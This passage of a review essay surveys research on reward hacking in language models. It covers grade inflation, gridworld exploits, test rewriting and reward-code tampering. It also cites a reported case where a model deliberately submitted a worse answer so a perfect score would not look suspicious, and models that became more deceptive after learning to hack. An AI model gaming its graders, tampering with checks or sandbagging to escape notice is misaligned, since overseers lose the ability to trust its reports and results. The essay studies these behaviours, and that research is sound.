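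The models could learn to inflate their grades without foresight. The training method, REINFORCE, compares each reward with a running average of recent ones. If the average is 0.7, a grade of 1 counts as 0.3 better than expected and a grade of 0.5 as 0.2 worse, so training makes the higher grade more likely. It also makes the answer that came before the higher grade more likely, whether or not that answer was right. This may be why Llama mostly abandoned the task, though Mistral still got 75 per cent of its arithmetic right while inflating its grades.

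Separating the grade from the reward removed much of the inflation in these models. Africa and Ting warn that this may not be enough for a model that understands its situation better. Such a model could inflate its grades to influence whether people deploy it, even if the grades never affect its reward.

### Gridworlds written as text

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) tested models in worlds from AI Safety Gridworlds, a set published in 2017. In several of these worlds, the observed reward, which the agent receives, differs from a hidden reward that measures what the designer wanted. The models saw each grid as text characters and knew which actions they could take, but the prompt did not state the goal, so they had to work out the task themselves.

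In the tomato-watering world, a bucket makes every tomato look watered. These are the average rewards over 100 episodes:

| Model | Observed reward | Hidden reward | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 13.26 | 3.41 | 9.85 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10.72 | 3.64 | 7.08 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 7.78 | 3.78 | 4.00 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 5.01 | 5.01 | 0 |

The model with no gap between observed and hidden reward also watered the most tomatoes, although all four models scored well below the estimated maximum hidden reward of 15. The gaps are consistent with the other three exploiting the bucket. But their observed rewards were below the estimated maximum of about 55, so they did not exploit it fully, and the scores don't show whether they understood what the bucket did.

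A good hidden score can be just as misleading. In another world, an agent should not avoid a tile that may shut it down. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 41.27 on the hidden measure, close to the maximum, because it mistook the tile for an object to collect. When the tile shut it down, it concluded that the object "must have been picked up".

The boat race tests whether stating the goal helps. The agent earns reward for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction, and the designer wants it to complete laps. GPT-5-mini ended up stepping on and off a single arrow. It wrote in its reasoning that it had been going back and forth, but it carried on. Çağatan and Zhao then told Qwen3-235B-Instruct that its objective was to complete laps.

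| Model and prompt | Hidden reward | Observed reward |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct, no goal stated | −9.06 | −19.94 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct, told to complete laps | 21.96 | 6.82 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking, no goal stated | 48.42 | 24.07 |

Stating the goal raised the hidden reward by 31 points, but the other model did far better without being told. Çağatan and Zhao conclude that an unclear prompt is not the main cause of the failure, which seems right. But these figures are weak evidence of gaming, because the observed reward rises with the hidden one in every row, and a model that scores −19.94 has not found a successful exploit. The model that knew the goal may just have been worse at steering round the track.

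Training gives clearer evidence. Çağatan and Zhao trained four smaller Qwen2.5 models (1.5 to 14 billion parameters) in the boat race and in a world with an absent supervisor, but not in the tomato world. In the supervisor world, a short route carries a penalty only when a supervisor is present, but the designer wants the agent to avoid it either way. Before training, all four models scored near the bottom on both measures and showed no gap like the one that appeared later.

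In the supervisor world, two of three runs with the 7-billion-parameter model reached an observed reward of about 25 and a hidden reward of about 10. The largest model reached an observed reward of about 40 and a hidden reward of about 25, although its training had not fully settled. In the boat race, both models learned to score without doing the task by going back and forth over an arrow, which earned an observed reward of about 22 and a hidden reward of about 0.

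The training method, GRPO, samples a group of attempts at the same task and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. Suppose four attempts all go back and forth and score 19, 20, 21 and 22. Training favours the last two, which teaches the model to go back and forth more efficiently. It can't teach the model to complete a lap if none of the attempts includes one. As in Metoyer's mazes, the learner misses the better behaviour because it seldom or never tries it.

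Neither finer-grained credit for individual steps nor a longer record of past moves helped. A prompt that encouraged exploration only delayed the result. A bonus for random behaviour either changed little or made the model incoherent. Çağatan and Zhao attribute this to the models' early competence, which leads them straight to the nearest reward.

The reward function was also partly responsible. Qwen3-235B-Thinking earned an observed reward of 24.07 by completing laps, only slightly more than the trained models earned with the exploit, so even a model that tried laps during training would have had little reason to prefer them.

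### Models that ignore a stated rule

Misunderstanding the task is a less likely explanation when stronger models game the score. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review published by MIRI, reproduces June 2025 results from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. METR gave a model a task it could cheat on and varied the instructions.

| Addition to the prompt | Attempts with reward hacking |
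|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the designer probably intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| The work will support Alzheimer's research, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

Differences of 10 or 15 points could be due to chance if METR ran each version only a few dozen times, but none of the instructions brought the rate near zero.

Some evidence suggests that models can game the score without regarding their method as cheating. According to Rogero, a 2026 benchmark by Kunvar Thaman found an explicit rationale in 72 per cent of reward-hacking episodes, and Thaman suggests that models often present exploits as legitimate problem-solving. In other cases, models do recognise that they are cheating. Rogero quotes OpenAI models that wrote "Let's hack" in their reasoning during training, and reports that some models mention an instruction not to cheat and then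 cheat anyway.

Models continued to game their scores in 2026. METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to reward hack in about 80 per cent of attempts at an early version of one set of coding tasks. In June, the software company Cursor used another model to review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at a coding benchmark. According to that review, Opus 4.8 had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out in 63 per cent of its successful attempts. In July, OpenAI models attacked the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on tests they were taking.

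More capable models do not always cheat more, though. Rogero cites two studies in which stronger models generally cheated more, each with one model family as an exception, and a third that found the opposite. *Reward Hacking*, a set of notes on Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives that model hack rates of 37.5 and 20 per cent on impossible coding problems under two conditions, both the lowest of any model compared. The same notes describe two cases in which the model altered a scoring system to always return a perfect score. This is reward tampering in the strict sense if the score is also the model's reward, but both cases came from a test of dangerous capabilities, not from training.

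Most of these reports describe single models or single sets of tasks. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compared models across eight settings, five of which involved no coding. In one, a customer service agent has to send every customer a link to rate its work. Its gaming score is the percentage of angry customers it doesn't send the link to minus the percentage of friendly ones, so an agent that withheld the link from 50 per cent of angry customers and 20 per cent of friendly ones would score 30 per cent.

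In one data-entry task, the model had to summarise an article, but the file was empty. Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the scoring program, saw that it checked only the format, and made up a summary. Every leading model in the study gamed the score at least some of the time in most settings. Grok 4 did so most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 did so least often.

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also tested four pairs of models, each made up of a model and a version of it that developers had trained to reason with reinforcement learning. The trained version gamed more often in every pair, with relative increases of between 32 and 170 per cent. On average, the rate rose by 301 per cent in coding settings and 43 per cent in the others, perhaps because much of the training consisted of coding problems.

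Part of the increase reflects ability, because some of the untrained models couldn't get far enough in a task to game it. All six models with adjustable reasoning effort gamed more at high effort than at low, although for three of them the difference was within the margin of error. The two Claude models gamed at least as often with no reasoning at all, so the effect is not simply that reasoning causes gaming. Letting a model give up, or telling it not to use a particular exploit, reduced gaming substantially but did not end it.

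Training on tasks that a model can game may also change its behaviour elsewhere. According to Rogero, Anthropic found in 2025 that a model became much more likely to deceive, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research after it learned to reward hack. Further training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks.

Anthropic had more success when it told the model during training that reward hacking was acceptable, a method called inoculation prompting. The same exploit then followed an instruction instead of breaking one, and the other bad behaviour spread less. What the model learned therefore depended both on the reward and on whether the exploit went against what people had asked for. Rogero notes that researchers understand the method poorly and have found gaps in it.

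### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A model that cheats despite instructions not to may be pursuing a high score, or it may be repeating a habit from training. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) introduces a way to measure how much the grader, meaning whatever process scores the model's output, influences a model's behavior. A model that tries to satisfy the grader and one that tries to satisfy the designer behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the designer wants.

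If a prompt describes a conflict between the intended task and the score, a capable model may recognise it as a test. GPT-5.5 did so, and submitted code in the style that users preferred. Højmark and colleagues instead changed the model's beliefs by training it on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, memos and textbooks.

Researchers took models from two stages in the training of OpenAI's o3, both before any safety training, and trained two copies of each. One copy learned that the grader rewards completing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could finish only by breaking its promise to be honest.

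| Stage of training | Broke the promise if the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise if the grader rewards honesty | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The last column applies the measure that Højmark and colleagues use in most of their other tests:

Δ = log[p₁ / (1 − p₁)] − log[p₂ / (1 − p₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The difference between the percentages would understate an effect on very common or very rare behaviour, because the rate has little room to change. The belief about the grader roughly doubled the early model's odds of breaking its promise and multiplied the late model's odds by about 68.

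Both copies had learned what the leadership wanted as well as what the grader rewarded, so ignorance of the developer's wishes cannot explain why the late model broke its promise. In some cases, the model acknowledged the conflict in its written reasoning. This is the clearest example so far of a model knowing an objective without acting on it.

An earlier version of the method, which changed beliefs about only one party, failed when Højmark and colleagues tried it on models they had trained to please a known party. A model trying to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a certain coding style, concluded that the leadership must want to comply, and adopted the style. Setting two parties against each other solved this problem. In a test on short programming tasks, the new method correctly identified whom each model was trying to please.

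They also ran the test on style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the late o3 model followed the grader more than the early one. The result changed little when the conflict was between two other parties, such as users and the leadership. In a separate experiment, training gpt-oss-120b to reward hack raised the average effect of beliefs about the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points.

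The invented documents could distort the results. Hu, Wright and colleagues found in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* that documents that merely discuss a model's tendency to reward hack can raise or lower its rate of hacking. Højmark and colleagues guarded against this by describing only what each party rewards, never how models behave. Any effect common to both sets of documents should also cancel when they compare the two copies. In the promise test, for example, the early model broke its promise less often after either set of documents, probably because both sets drew attention to honesty.

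The results also come from unfinished models on coding tasks, not from the o3 that OpenAI released. But Højmark and colleagues cite signs of similar behaviour in other companies' models. According to Anthropic's system cards, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 speculated in its reasoning about what a grader would check. In one case, a Claude Mythos model gained access to the correct answers and submitted a deliberately worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

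Written reasoning does not reveal every case of gaming. In tests designed to elicit it, the two o3 models mentioned graders in 30 to 32 per cent of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 per cent, so at least some of those actions came without any mention of it. Anthropic also examined the internal activity of Claude Fable 5 and found that it represented easily hacked tasks differently from others. When researchers suppressed the model's representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward in training.

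### Does reward become the goal?

A model can game a score without wanting reward. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* points out that people use the term both when training strengthens high-scoring behaviour that nobody wanted and when a model cheats on a task set in a prompt. After training, a model gets no reward for cheating on a task. It may still cheat because it learned to please graders, but the cheating alone does not show this.

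In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner counts a system as a reward optimiser only if it reliably chooses reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. Turner does not expect training with methods such as PPO and REINFORCE to produce one. Suppose a person presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the processes that were active at the time, which were probably about rubbish. When the robot later discovers what the button does, its training has given it no reason to seize the button. If it cares about rubbish, it has a reason to leave the button alone, because pressing it could train that concern away.

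Turner answers the objection that training selects for systems that get high reward by arguing that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the goal is the only red object in every training world, selecting for reward also selects for reaching red objects. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, yet people do not mainly care about that.

Turner's essay is about systems that learn behaviour directly. In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, the AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes reaches a similar conclusion about agents that plan with a learned model. Whenever such an agent receives more or less reward than it predicted, a simple process adjusts how desirable the agent finds whatever it is thinking about. The agent then plans for the outcomes it finds desirable, which need not include reward.

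Byrnes argues that whichever concept predicts the reward first tends to keep the credit. Suppose a robot gets a reward of 1 whenever it cleans the floor, and each adjustment to a concept's desirability is half the prediction error. The desirability of a clean floor rises from 0 to 0.5, then 0.75, and after ten rounds to 0.999. If the robot now learns that a number in its memory also rises when the floor is clean, the number gains almost no desirability, because the clean floor already predicts the reward with an error of only 0.001.

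This differs from the argument about the box and the camera, where Cohen assumes that the agent plans for reward and considers only what the agent believes reward to be. Byrnes does not rule out wireheading. An agent might acquire a weak drive to prefer more reward if all else is equal, or a strong drive to care only about reward. Byrnes thinks almost all people have at most the weak drive, and expects something similar in machines trained this way.

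The protection disappears when reward arrives without the task being done. Suppose a sensor fault gives the robot a reward of 1 while the floor is dirty. There is no clean floor to account for the reward, so the error is about 1, and the stored number may rise by 0.5 in a single step. Something similar happens each time a language model successfully cheats on a coding test. The model earns reward for a wrong program, so training can strengthen its attention to the test but not its concern for a working program. Most language models do not learn exactly as Byrnes describes, but Turner's account implies the same thing because it depends on what was active when the reward came.

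Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to increase for a related reason. Working out what the grader rewards is useful in almost every training task, whereas most other habits help in only a few. In 2022, Turner considered whether training on many kinds of task might strengthen thoughts about reward in all of them, but argued that it would select equally for doing the tasks themselves. Turner left open how this would change if training began with a language model. Such a model already has concepts of tests and graders, so training can strengthen thoughts about them from the start.

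An experiment with two small models suggests that this happens. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) trained the models on programming problems and let them rewrite the tests that scored their work, without suggesting it. From the first step, the models rewrote the tests in many of their attempts. Most of these attempts failed because the models' own programs could not pass the new tests. The models then went back to trying to solve the problems but seldom succeeded. After about 25 steps they returned to rewriting the tests, this time so that any program would pass.

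The models returned to cheating because honest solutions too rarely earned reward. On easier problems, one of the two models kept solving honestly and never returned to cheating. When Wu and Tang limited how many correct solutions could count towards each update, both models returned to cheating sooner. Training strengthened whichever of the models' existing approaches earned reward, and the models did not steadily pursue reward by any available means.

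Wu and Tang also looked for concepts in the models' internal activity. When they compared a cheating attempt with a non-cheating one, the cheating attempt scored higher on a pattern associated with taking shortcuts 97 per cent of the time. For unrelated patterns such as wordiness, the figure was 51 to 57 per cent. Patterns for deception and for awareness of evaluation tracked cheating less closely than the shortcut pattern did. This suggests opportunism more than a plan to fool a grader, at least in models of this size.

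Other experiments found that reward hacking does not always generalize. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes a model that learned a wide range of exploits and "some light drive" to use them, but no general disposition to do so. It sometimes found new exploits in unfamiliar settings, but did not become dangerous in other ways. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that reinforcement learning produced less hacking than expected across about 750 coding problems. The researchers suspect that Qwen 3 models do not generalize hacking from one problem to another. GPT-OSS models generalized it much more readily in separate experiments that trained models on examples.

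Few experiments have come close to meeting Turner's standard. The self-grading models earned reward without doing the task, but they never had to choose between the two. The late o3 model gave up honesty but kept to its task. Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024) came closer. In that study, a model trained on a series of tasks it could game altered its own reward code in 45 of 32,768 trials, while a model without this training never tried to in 100,000.

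The evidence so far favours a position between the two sides. Turner was right that training with reward does not automatically make reward a system's main goal, and none of these experiments shows a model whose only goal is reward. But a model that had learned only to do its tasks would not break a promise nearly ten times as often because of what it believed about the grader. Reinforcement learning has made some models tend to do whatever the grader seems to reward, and this tendency appears strongest in settings that resemble training. Such a model may correctly identify what its users want and still give that less weight than its guess about how the grader will score the result.
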